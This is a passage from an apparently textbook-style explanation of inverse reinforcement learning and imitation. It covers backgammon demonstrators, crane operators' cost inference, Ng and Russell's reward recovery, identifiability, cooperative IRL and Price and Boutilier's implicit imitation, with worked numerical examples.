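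Hoki and Kaneko also tested how much the demonstrators' skill matters. They repeated the training with equal numbers of games by amateurs in five rating bands and played each resulting function against the one trained on grandmaster games. The functions from the two weakest bands won 33 and 35 per cent of their games, and those from the two strongest won 43 and 42 per cent. Better demonstrators therefore produced better learners, but the learners still learned a good deal from even the weakest amateurs' moves. The amateurs had only 30 seconds a move, whereas most of the professional games allowed hours, so haste may explain part of the difference. But training on the amateur games started from weights already fitted to the stronger players' games, which probably narrowed the gap.

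### Playing for wins or for points

The rules of backgammon leave one part of the objective open. A player who finishes before the opponent has removed any pieces wins a *gammon*, which counts double. A player can therefore aim to win as many games as possible or to collect as many points as possible, and the best move may differ. Suppose a player has two options with these results per 100 games, all at the basic stake:

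| Move | Single wins | Gammons | Single losses | Games won | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | +0.20 |
| Attacking | 30 | 25 | 45 | 55% | +0.35 |

An expert playing for points attacks. A learner that wants to win games would infer that attacking is better and lose five more games in every hundred as a result, even though the expert made no mistake. This conflict arises in real play, for example in the "blitz", which Tesauro and Sejnowski describe as an all-out attack in which a player takes extra risk for the chance of a gammon.

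The expert's aim can even change from game to game. In a match won by the first player to reach a set number of points, a player who needs one more point gains nothing from a gammon and should choose the safe move. A learner that plays every game for points would infer the wrong values from that choice, unless the record included the score.

In 1988, Tesauro recorded only his preferred moves, and he tested the networks by counting games won, with no extra credit for gammons. If he had been playing for points, he tested the networks on a slightly different objective from the one behind their training data. He could specify the objective directly for the self-taught programs, and he gave TD-Gammon separate outputs for single wins and gammons by each side so that it could weigh a gammon at its full value.

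## Šuc and Bratko: inferring a crane operator's costs from control traces

No rule specifies how much a crane's load may swing for the sake of speed, so operators must judge this trade-off themselves. In *Skill Reconstruction as Induction of LQ Controllers with Subgoals*, Šuc and Bratko (1997) tried to reconstruct operators' skill from recordings of their work, known as *control traces*. They used a branch of control theory that expresses such trade-offs as numerical costs.

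### A skill that operators could not put into words

The task comes from loading container ships. A trolley runs along a horizontal track, and the container hangs from it on a rope. *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (Šuc and Bratko, 1999) describes a simulator with the dimensions of the cranes in the port of Koper. The operator applies one force to the trolley and another along the rope. The trolley must travel from position 0 to position 60 while the rope lengthens from 20 to 32. The state consists of the trolley's position, the rope's angle, the rope's length, and the rate of change of each. The operator should finish as quickly as possible with the load almost still, but hard acceleration makes the load swing.

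*Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) reports experiments in which six volunteers each made 200 attempts at a task on a crane simulator. They saw only moving columns on a screen and did not know that they were operating a crane. All six had managed the task after eight to ten hours of practice.

The operators' skill was hard to explain. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko recounts that researchers asked crane operators for instructions that a novice or a program could follow. Attempts to turn the instructions into working programs never succeeded. One operator advised changing the force "a little before the next minimum" of an oscillating speed. A program would need a specific length of time for "a little" and a way to detect that a minimum is coming.

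The same thing happened with a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Two students who had done it by hand spent about a week writing control programs, typically about 30 lines long. None of the programs completed the task, though a one-line formula from control theory can. The students explained that some of their decisions were reflexes, and that they had relied on how long a variable had been moving in one direction, which their programs could not take into account.

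### From a recording to a controller with a goal

Researchers therefore turned to the recordings, and most used behavioural cloning, usually with decision trees or similar rules. According to Šuc and Bratko, typically well under half of the resulting controllers worked, and small changes to the task could make the rest fail. On the crane, the main problem was large swings as the trolley neared its destination. A cloned rule contains no goal, so it provides no target to steer back toward when the crane drifts away from the recorded states.

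The 1997 method adds a goal. According to Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, the program learns an approximate model of how the crane responds to the controls. It uses this model to divide the recording into stages and identify the subgoal the operator appears to be pursuing in each. The finished clone is essentially a linear-quadratic (LQ) controller.

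LQ control assumes that the system is linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the controls. It also assumes a quadratic cost, which at each moment is a weighted sum of the squared deviations from the goal and the squared forces the controller applies. A large weight on the rope's angle makes the controller move the load gently, while a large weight on the distance to the goal makes it move the load quickly. Once an engineer has chosen the weights, standard equations give the best controller, whose forces are always fixed multiples of the deviations.

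Imitating an operator reverses this calculation by finding weights that make the operator's responses optimal. Subgoals help because an operator may aim for different things at different times. The fastest student, for example, let the load swing early and damped it later, which is hard to describe as a steady approach to one final state.

Camacho and Brazdil report that the LQ clones had no difficulty controlling the swing and did better than earlier clones built from regression trees. They attribute this robustness to the controller having a goal and accounting for the crane's dynamics. Šuc and Bratko (2000) likewise found in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* that learning the operator's intended path separately from the system's dynamics usually worked better than direct cloning.

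### Kalman's question

Kalman had posed the reversed calculation more than 30 years earlier, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He called it the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the costs for which a given control rule is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs. A stable rule is optimal for some such cost exactly when its feedback does not magnify the effect of variations in the system's components at any frequency. Some stable rules fail this test, so an operator can reliably bring a system to its goal without being optimal for any quadratic cost.

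A crane with one variable is enough to show what the inverse calculation recovers. Let x be the trolley's distance from its goal and u the distance the operator moves it in one step:

x′ = x + u

Each step costs qx² + ru², so q is the weight on being away from the goal and r is the weight on effort. There is no discounting. The value function, here the lowest possible total cost from x onward, has the form V(x) = px² and satisfies the Bellman equation

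px² = min over u of [qx² + ru² + p(x + u)²]

1. At the best u, a slightly larger or smaller push makes no difference to the total, so ru + p(x + u) = 0. This gives u = −Kx, where K = p/(r + p).
2. Solving for p gives p = rK/(1 − K).
3. Substituting both results into the Bellman equation gives q/r = K²/(1 − K).

An observer who sees what fraction K of the remaining distance the operator covers at each step can therefore calculate q/r. Here are two operators who start 60 units from the goal:

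| | Cautious operator | Vigorous operator |
|---|---|---|
| K | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Size of first push | 30 | 48 |
| Steps to get within 1 unit of the goal | 6 | 3 |
| Implied q/r | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| p, if r = 1 | 1 | 4 |

Only the ratio of q to r can be recovered, because multiplying both by ten makes p ten times larger but leaves K unchanged, just as positive scaling leaves a ranking of policies unchanged. The ratio is exact, whereas the van's turn at the junction gave only an inequality, because the crane operator chose from a continuous range instead of two options. The chosen push must be at least as good as one slightly harder and one slightly softer, and together these comparisons leave only one possible ratio.

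Subgoals make the inference harder. A first push of 30 units could come from the cautious operator heading for the final goal 60 units away, or from the vigorous operator heading for a subgoal 37.5 units away, since 0.8 × 37.5 = 30. The next push distinguishes them, because the cautious operator moves another 15 units and the vigorous one only 6. But if the subgoal may have changed between the two pushes, either operator could have made both. The weights a program infers therefore depend on where it divides the recording into stages.

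### The price of someone else's weights

Suppose a learner has r = 1 and q = 3.2, so its own best rule is K = 0.8, which gives a total cost of 4.0x² from a starting distance x. It watches the cautious operator and adopts K = 0.5 instead. Its first step costs 3.2x² + 0.25x² = 3.45x². The distance then halves at every step, so each step costs a quarter as much as the one before, and the total is 3.45x²/(1 − 0.25) = 4.6x². This is 15 per cent above the learner's minimum on every trip. In the opposite case, a learner with q = 0.5 and r = 1 that adopts K = 0.8 has a total cost of about 1.19x², compared with a minimum of 1.0x².

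As at the junction, copying the behaviour is as bad for the learner as inferring values from it, because both give K = 0.5. But if a heavier load halves the effect of each push, a copied rule still uses K = 0.5, while a learner that has inferred q/r = 0.5 can recalculate and get K ≈ 0.59. That learner has adapted correctly to the new load but is still making the operator's trade-off.

### Behaviour that positive costs cannot explain

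A third operator has K = 1.2. Starting 60 units away, this operator pushes 72 units, overshoots by 12, comes back and overshoots by 2.4, and is within 1 unit of the goal after three steps. The vigorous operator passes through the same distances (60, 12, 2.4 and 0.48) with smaller pushes. If distance and effort both have positive weights, the vigorous operator's rule gives a lower weighted total, so the overshooting rule cannot be optimal.

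For K = 1.2, the formula gives q/r = −7.2, so one of the weights must be negative. If q = 7.2 and r = −1, which would mean the operator enjoys pushing, the overshooting rule has the lowest total cost of any rule that brings the trolley to rest at the goal. If the trolley never had to settle, ever larger pushes would lower the total cost without limit. It is surely more likely that the operator is clumsy, but the calculation cannot give that explanation because it assumes the operator acts optimally.

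In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) took published mathematical models of people performing tracking tasks and calculated which costs each operator would have been minimising. They could not solve for every weight in the cost function, so they set the weight on control to 1 and allowed only squared terms. They also ignored the operators' reaction times. Several of the resulting weights were negative, as if the operator had wanted larger errors.

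Obermayer and Muckler doubted this interpretation. They noted that a method that allows only squared terms might make an operator who minimises the absolute size of the error look irrational. The models might also have left out something the operators were responding to, and in one case adding a missing variable made the weights positive. Because they generally had only one subject per condition, they could not decide between these explanations.

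Allowing a more flexible cost removes the negative results but makes the inference much less informative. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear feedback rule of this kind is optimal for some quadratic cost if the cost may include products of the state and the control. In the one-variable case, the cost (u + Kx)² is zero when u = −Kx and positive otherwise, so whatever K an operator uses is optimal for the cost built from that K. Under this cost, the operator's only goal is to behave as already observed. A cost of the same form also fits the cautious and vigorous operators, so the calculation gives q/r = 0.5 and q/r = 3.2 only because it rules out products from the start.

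### Different aims or different skills

Real operators showed a similar difference between cautious and vigorous driving. Urbančič observed that some volunteers avoided large swings but took longer, while others accelerated hard and then had to balance the load delicately at the end. Bratko and Šuc (2003), in *Qualitative Data Mining and Its Applications*, compared two operators, S and L. S never let the load swing far. The rules they extracted from S's recording relate the trolley's speed to its position for almost the whole trip and to the rope's angle only at the very end. L accelerated vigorously, reduced the resulting swing, and finished in 20 to 30 per cent less time than S. L's rules involve the angle from the start.

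If S and L both behaved optimally, they had different costs, and S's costs put more weight on avoiding swing. A learner trained on S's recording would then acquire a different objective from one trained on L's, although both operators were competent. Pooling the recordings might give an average objective that describes neither operator.

However, both operators were told to finish as quickly as possible with the load almost still. Bratko and Šuc attribute L's style to skill: L could let the load swing widely because L knew how to reduce the swing. S may have wanted speed just as much and kept the load steady because a large swing would have been hard to recover from. If so, an inverse calculation that assumes optimality would represent S's lack of skill as a dislike of swing. A program with quicker and more precise control than S would then be more cautious than it needed to be.

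After Urbančič's volunteers discussed their strategies, one volunteer's best time fell from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds. His overall strategy had not changed, and he credited the improvement to one numerical detail he had not known before. Weights fitted to his recordings from before and after the discussion might well differ, even though he was trying to finish quickly both times.

Obermayer and Muckler had already written that different strategies may be different routes to the same goals or "attempts at achieving different goals". It is hard to tell which from recordings of people at the controls. It might help to show S a fast run with a large swing and a slow, steady one, and ask which S would rather have produced, since answering doesn't require any skill at operating the crane.

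Šuc and Bratko's later work partly avoids the problem. In 1999, they used a recording of their fastest operator to derive a formula for the trolley's desired speed at each position and rope angle. A controller that followed the formula finished sooner than the operator had. So if the operator cared only about time, the recording was not optimal, and any cost function that makes it optimal does not match what the operator wanted.

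They then reduced the formula to rules without numbers: speed up over the first part of the track, slow down over the rest, and go faster as the rope's angle increases. Many controllers fit these rules, and experiments with randomly generated ones showed that success did not depend on the exact numbers. A learner can therefore take the rules from the operator and choose the numbers to suit its own balance between speed and swing. It must still want the load to stop where the operator wanted it to, because the rule about slowing down depends on that destination.

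## Ng and Russell: recovering the demonstrator's reward function

The crane calculation requires quadratic costs and a crane that responds linearly. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped both requirements and asked, for any problem with a finite number of states, which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. This is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). They wanted the reward function because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Someone who knows it can work out a new policy when circumstances change, such as when the crane carries a heavier load.

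### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Suppose a person spends each hour at home, in a library or in a café, and can move from any of the three to any other. The person always chooses the café for the next hour. The discount factor is 0.9. Ng and Russell's result describes every reward function for which this behaviour is optimal. It uses five symbols:

- R is a list of N numbers, one reward for each of the N states.
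- a₁ is the action the demonstrator takes. It may differ between states, but relabelling the actions gives the chosen one the same name everywhere.
- P_a is a table with N rows and N columns. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that action a leads from state i to state j.
- γ is the discount factor, which must be below 1.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged.

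The derivation has four steps.

1. Under the demonstrator's policy, a state is worth its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads, so V = R + γP_a₁V.
2. Collecting the terms in V gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. Each entry of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another, so the formula adds up the rewards of all future visits.
3. Taking another action a once and then returning to the policy is worth R + γP_aV. A policy is optimal exactly when no such single departure would improve it. Because R depends only on the current state, it cancels from the comparison and leaves P_a₁V ≥ P_aV.
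4. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition on R:

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The inequality has one row per state and must hold in every row. It expresses the demonstrator's action preferences with rewards, rather than values, as the unknowns. The reward functions that satisfy it make up the *feasible reward set*.

For the person in the café, staying there forever is worth 10 times the café's reward. Being at home is worth the reward at home plus 9 times the café's reward, so the difference is the café's reward minus the reward at home. The same calculation applies to the library. The behaviour is therefore optimal whenever the café's reward is at least as high as each of the other two.

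R = 0 always satisfies the condition because it makes the left-hand side zero. If every state has zero reward, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one excludes R = 0 but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

### Picking one answer

Ng and Russell chose among the feasible reward functions with a *linear program*, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. It favours rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best one by a wide margin. In each state, the margin is the smallest value that the left-hand side of the inequality takes over the other actions. The program maximises

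(sum of the margins over all states) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards)

while keeping every reward between −R_max and R_max. Without that cap, it could widen the margins forever by multiplying all the rewards. The penalty λ expresses a preference for simple explanations with rewards in few places.

In the café example, the margin in every state is the café's reward minus the larger of the other two. With R_max = 1, the answer depends on λ as follows:

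| λ | Home | Library | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ng and Russell noticed this sudden drop to zero and suggested setting the penalty just below the point where it happens. Here, that gives a reward only for the café. This is a sensible guess, but the person would have behaved the same way if they liked the library nearly as much as the café.

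When there are too many states to list, the method writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and checks the inequalities only on a sample of states. No set of weights may satisfy them all, so the program tolerates violations but counts them double. A further version needs only recordings of the demonstrator and a simulator:

1. Estimate from the recordings how much of each feature the demonstrator accumulates, with later amounts discounted.
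2. Estimate the same totals for a randomly chosen policy.
3. Find weights, each between −1 and 1, that put the demonstrator as far as possible ahead of every policy tried so far.
4. Compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 3.

Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but still an important first step.

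### Three experiments

Ng and Russell first used a grid of 25 squares. The demonstrator travels from the bottom left corner to the top right, the only square with a reward. It moves in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, the program produced an uneven reward function with some negative values. A suitable penalty brought the result close to the true function, with a reward of about 1 at the goal and about 0 elsewhere.

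The second test was the "mountain car", which starts in a valley and has an engine too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top. Ng and Russell divided position and velocity into a grid of 120 by 120 states, checked the inequalities on 5,000 of them, and built the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of position. The resulting reward was almost flat at about −2.5. This matches the true reward apart from its scale, since a constant penalty per step makes the fastest route best whether the penalty is 1 or 2.5.

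The third experiment tested the version for recordings on a continuous grid, where each move covers a fifth of the grid's width, with some added noise. By the later rounds, the policy computed from the inferred reward differed from the demonstrator's in only a small fraction of states. Ng and Russell could not detect a significant difference between the two policies' values under the true reward.

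In all these experiments, the demonstrator was a computed optimal policy, and the true reward was about as simple as a reward can be. The tests suited the method because its penalty favours simple rewards. Recovering the reward function of a person who weighs a dozen considerations would be harder.

### What the behaviour leaves open

The scale of the rewards remains unknown, as it did for the crane operators' costs. If rewards can depend on the whole transition from one state to the next, potential-based shaping makes them ambiguous in a second way. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward preserves the ranking of actions within a state, as at the junction, but it may change the ranking of *states*, because Φ can differ between them.

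If the rewards are 0 at home, 0 in the library and 1 in the café, and Φ is 5 in the café and 0 elsewhere, then moving to the café adds 4.5 to the reward, staying there subtracts 0.5, and leaving subtracts 5.

| | Home | Library | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before shaping | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Value after shaping | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Advantage of choosing the café next, before and after | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

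The person still goes to the café from everywhere, and prefers it by the same margin, but the café now has the lowest value. A learner that scores states and moves to the one with the highest score, as Utgoff and Clouse's programs do, would go home if it used the second row of values. To act correctly, it must also count the extra reward for entering the café.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, whereas an observer usually sees only one. In a single environment, many reward changes other than shaping and rescaling also leave the behaviour unchanged, such as raising the library's reward from 0 to 0.9.

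Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless when every compatible reward function leads to the same outcome. For example, they all give the same prediction of where the person will go tomorrow. But if the café closes, the person would go to the library under a reward function that gives the library 0.9, or home under one that gives home 0.9, and their past behaviour is equally consistent with both. Rewards appealed to Ng and Russell because they transfer to new situations, but that depends on having found the right reward function among the compatible ones.

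### Narrowing the set

Curiously, a demonstrator who chooses somewhat at random reveals more than a perfect one. If the person at the café occasionally went elsewhere, and went to the library more often than home, an observer would learn how those two compare. Cao and colleagues study a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which they treat as valuing unpredictability slightly for its own sake. They prove that if the demonstrator follows policy π with a known noise level τ, then every compatible reward function has the form

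f(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here v can be any function of states, and each choice gives exactly one reward function, whose value function is v. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies n(k − 1) independent facts, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. The terms in v have the form of shaping, with Φ = −v. So if the size of the noise is known, the policy determines the scale and the library's reward, and leaves the reward function undetermined only up to shaping.

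Removing that too requires separating an action's immediate reward from the rewards it leads to later. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can do this by watching behaviour under the same reward function with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The delivery van at the junction illustrates how. Let x be the payment on the left-hand road, y the payment at the market and r the payment on the right-hand road, all unknown to the observer.

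1. A driver with a discount factor of 0.9 and noise level 1 turns Left 98 per cent of the time, which means that Left is worth 4 more than Right. So x + 0.9y − r = 4.
2. An impatient driver with a discount factor of 0.4 turns Left only 27 per cent of the time, which means that Left is worth 1 less. So x + 0.4y − r = −1.
3. Subtracting gives 0.5y = 5, so the market pays 10, and the left-hand road pays 5 less than the right-hand one.

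Either driver's choices alone would have been consistent with a market that pays nothing. Even with both drivers' choices, the observer cannot tell whether the roads pay 1 and 6 or 101 and 106, because the van never returns to the junction, so adding the same amount to both roads changes no decision. Cao and colleagues' condition excludes such cases. When it holds, the observer recovers all the rewards up to a single constant added to every one.

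The size of the difference between the discount factors matters in practice. If they were 0.9 and 0.89, the two gaps would be 4 and 3.9, and an error of 0.1 in measuring one gap could change the market's apparent payment from 10 to 0 or 20. Cao and colleagues also show that one noisy demonstrator can be enough if it works to a deadline with a known final payoff and can reach the states in varied enough ways. Its choices change as the deadline approaches, which helps separate immediate from later rewards.

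Other researchers accept that the set will stay large and try to estimate all of it from data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this with several imperfect demonstrators and no perfect one. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's losses stay within a certain allowance, or *slack*. Earlier work had added suboptimal demonstrations to optimal ones to shrink the set.

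Suppose Ann always goes to the café and Ben always goes to the library, and each loses at most 1 unit of reward an hour compared with the best available choice. Ann's behaviour implies that the library is at most 1 unit better than the café, and Ben's implies that the café is at most 1 unit better than the library. Together, they show that the two rewards differ by at most 1 unit, which neither shows alone.

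This inference requires Ann and Ben to want the same thing. If Ann loves coffee and Ben loves books, the combined set describes neither of them. The calculation with two drivers has the same requirement, so both methods assume that the *demonstrators* have the same objective, even before a learner is involved.

### Goals and mistakes

All these results also assume some link between what the demonstrator wants and what it does. An observer who assumes the wrong link can infer the wrong goal. Suppose an impatient driver always turns Right, and an observer who knows that the roads have rewards of 1 and 6 assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The observer will conclude that the market's reward is at most about 5.6, when it is 10, because the observer mistakes the driver's impatience for a lack of interest in the market. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*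 (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far real behaviour may depart from the standard models before those models lead to false conclusions about the reward.

Could an observer avoid the problem by inferring the link along with the goal? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle both. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects them. The person who always goes to the café might be any of these:

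- someone who enjoys the café and plans well;
- someone who cares about nothing and goes there by fixed habit;
- someone who hates the café and reliably picks the worst option.

Watching the person in more environments does not help, because each account can be extended to cover whatever they do there. The problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity Cao and colleagues resolve.

Preferring the simplest account does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. A sensible account and its opposite are about equally simple, because it takes only a few extra instructions to flip the sign of the reward and make the planner minimise instead of maximise. The account in terms of pure habit is close to the simplest possible, because it contains little more than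 the behaviour itself.

A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a realistic account is longer, since nobody has formally defined one. Even without this conjecture, simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

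Their own remedy is to add *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree on when someone else is acting irrationally. The Boltzmann-rational model already assumes that β is positive. An observer cannot infer this from the data, because the model's probabilities depend only on the product βQ, which stays the same if β and Q both change sign. This assumption rules out the person who hates the café.

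That assumption is modest, and few people would dispute it for a competent adult on an ordinary day. But ruling out perversity is easier than distinguishing a goal from a systematic error. The cautious crane operator might have disliked swing or lacked the skill to reduce it, and a positive β is compatible with both explanations. An observer needs a more specific assumption about the operator's skill to choose between them. Researchers have built such assumptions into models that account for particular biases, including short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, while inferring people's preferences. The inferred preferences can still be wrong if a person has a bias that the model omits.

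### When the learner adopts the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not require the observer to share the demonstrator's objective, because the inference involves only the demonstrator's choices and values. Ng and Russell suggested using IRL to study how bees weigh nectar against flying distance and the risk from wind and predators. A biologist can do this without sharing the bees' goals. Similarly, a driver joining a motorway can infer that the driver behind is in a hurry and make room, without being in a hurry too.

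The assumption that the learner and demonstrator share an objective becomes necessary when the learner optimises the inferred reward as its own. In a survey of inverse reinforcement learning, Arora and Doshi (2018) note that a learner that shares the demonstrator's environment and goals can use the inferred reward unchanged.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) developed the method solely for this use. They were interested in tasks such as driving, where people struggle to specify how much each consideration should count. They assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the policy's expected discounted total of each feature. The algorithm alternates between finding weights under which the demonstrator beats all the learner's policies so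 far and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator an advantage of more than ε.

At that point, the learner can mix its policies so that the mixture's feature totals lie within ε of the demonstrator's. For any weights of length at most 1, the mixture's value then differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε. The learner therefore performs about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard, without having to resolve the ambiguity of rewards by finding the true weights.

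The guarantee covers *any* such weights, including the learner's own, but that is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the features are speed and comfort, and two driving styles are available:

| Style | Speed total | Comfort total | Value to a demonstrator with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Value to a learner with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Smooth | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

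The demonstrator drives fast. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals gets 0.42, the value of fast driving to the learner, when it could have had 0.80. For their experiments, Abbeel and Ng recorded several driving styles in a simulator, including one that consisted of hitting as many other cars as possible. The algorithm learned that style too, as intended, but nothing in the method would have prevented this if the engineer had wanted a safe driver.

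### Wanting the person to have coffee

A helpful robot should not always copy a person's reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. A robot can learn this by IRL, but if it adopts the desire as its own, it will want coffee for itself when it should want the person to have coffee.

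The problem comes from how a reward function refers to its owner. While Alice is the only one acting, her behaviour fits both a function that gives a reward when Alice has coffee and one that gives a reward when "the agent" has coffee. If the first is installed in a robot, the robot is rewarded when Alice has coffee. With the second, the robot becomes "the agent" and could end up competing with Alice for the last cup, despite having copied her reward function perfectly.

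Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by treating the situation as a game with two players, a person and a robot:

1. The reward depends on the state, on both players' actions and on a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants.
2. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ.
3. Both players receive the same reward, which is the person's.
4. The robot updates its probabilities as it watches the person act, and chooses its own actions to maximise the reward it expects under them.

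Price and Boutilier assume that two independent agents have congruent objectives, which may be false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the shared objective part of the robot's specification by defining the robot's payoff as the person's reward. The robot is therefore built to pursue the person's reward but has to learn what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of strategies for the robot and the person reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot observe everything.

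The game also changes what the person should do. Ordinary IRL assumes the demonstrator acts as it would if nobody were learning from it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way can leave both players worse off. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The robot starts by considering every split between 0 and 1 equally likely.

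| The person makes | Worth now | The robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Two staples would be the better choice for someone working alone, but choosing them would suggest a strong preference for staples. The person gives up 0.02 of reward to show the robot that the two items are worth nearly the same. To interpret the choice correctly, the robot must take into account that the person is teaching. If it assumes ordinary optimal behaviour, it will conclude that the person values the two items exactly equally.

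The cooperative model does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because the robot still needs a model of how the person's behaviour depends on θ. It also leaves the designer to decide whose reward counts when, for example, two people in an office want the last cup of coffee. The model suits only a robot whose job is to serve the person it watches. A delivery company that watches a competitor's vans may want to learn where the roads lead without adopting the competitor's reasons for taking them, because it has its own customers.

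## Price and Boutilier: using a demonstrator's experience but one's own reward

After pointing out the assumption of congruent objectives, Price and Boutilier built a method called *implicit imitation* that avoids it and would suit the delivery company. The learner finds out from the demonstrator only that a route exists, ignores the demonstrator's preference for it, and uses its own rewards to decide whether to take it.

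The learner knows its own reward function from the start, even for states it has never visited, but it doesn't know where its actions lead. At every step it sees the demonstrator's state but not the demonstrator's action. The two agents move through the same set of states, and neither affects the other's movements or rewards, which rules out cases where they compete for something only one can have.

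### From observed moves to values

The method has four steps:

1. For each state s, the learner counts how often the demonstrator went from s to each next state t. If the demonstrator left s 20 times and arrived at t on 18 of them, the learner estimates the probability of that move, Pr_m(s, t), at 0.9.
2. The learner values the demonstrator's behaviour by its own rewards: V_m(s) = R_o(s) + γ Σ Pr_m(s, t) V_m(t), where the sum runs over all next states t.
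3. When it updates its own values, it includes the demonstrator's move as one more option: V(s) = R_o(s) + γ max{ max over a of Σ Pr_o(s, a, t) V(t), Σ Pr_m(s, t) V(t) }.
4. It ignores that option in states where its own experience is the better guide.

The letters m and o stand for "mentor" and "observer", the original names for demonstrator and learner. V_m combines the demonstrator's movements with the learner's rewards. Neither formula includes the demonstrator's reward function.

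If the learner can make every move the demonstrator makes, it can earn V_m by copying the demonstrator. Its best policy must be worth at least that much, so V_m(s) ≤ V(s), where V is the learner's optimal value. This lower bound holds whatever the demonstrator wants, even if it is incompetent.

The extra option in step 3 is redundant in principle, because the demonstrator's move has the same effect as one of the learner's own actions. A learner that already knew where its actions led would gain nothing from it. But it can help a great deal early in learning. Suppose a learner has visited a state 20 times and tried each of four actions five times. If it has also seen the demonstrator pass through 20 times, it has 20 observations of a single move. It may also have 20 observations of the demonstrator's move in states it has never reached itself.

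These observations let the learner value a route before travelling it. Suppose the demonstrator passes through four states and then a fifth, where the learner would collect a reward of 10 and stop. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards on the way, the five states have values of 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The learner can follow these rising values to the reward even if the demonstrator was heading somewhere else.

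The learner still has to find out which action produces each move. At first, it tries the action whose estimated outcomes most resemble the demonstrator's. It also recalculates the value of each state the demonstrator leaves, which concentrates its computation on the states the demonstrator visits.

Step 4 keeps the learner from relying on estimates drawn from too few observations. The learner has two estimates, one based on the demonstrator's move and one on its own best action. It subtracts c times each estimate's uncertainty, σ, from that estimate, then uses the estimate with the higher result. Suppose the demonstrator's move looks worth 8 with σ = 1, and the learner's best action looks worth 6 with σ = 0.2. If c is 5, the results are 3 and 5, so the learner keeps its own estimate of 6. At least 96 per cent of any probability distribution lies within five σ of the mean. Price and Boutilier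 (2003), in *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning*, later recast the method so that the learner combines its prior knowledge, its own experience and its observations of experts.

A learner that explores enough eventually converges on the policy that is best by its own rewards, whether or not it watches a demonstrator and whatever the demonstrator's goal is.

### The misled learner at the junction

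The three learners at the junction all watch the demonstrator turn Left. Implicit imitation gives them these lower bounds:

| Left is worth, to the learner | Right is worth, to the learner | Lower bound from the demonstrator | Value of the learner's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

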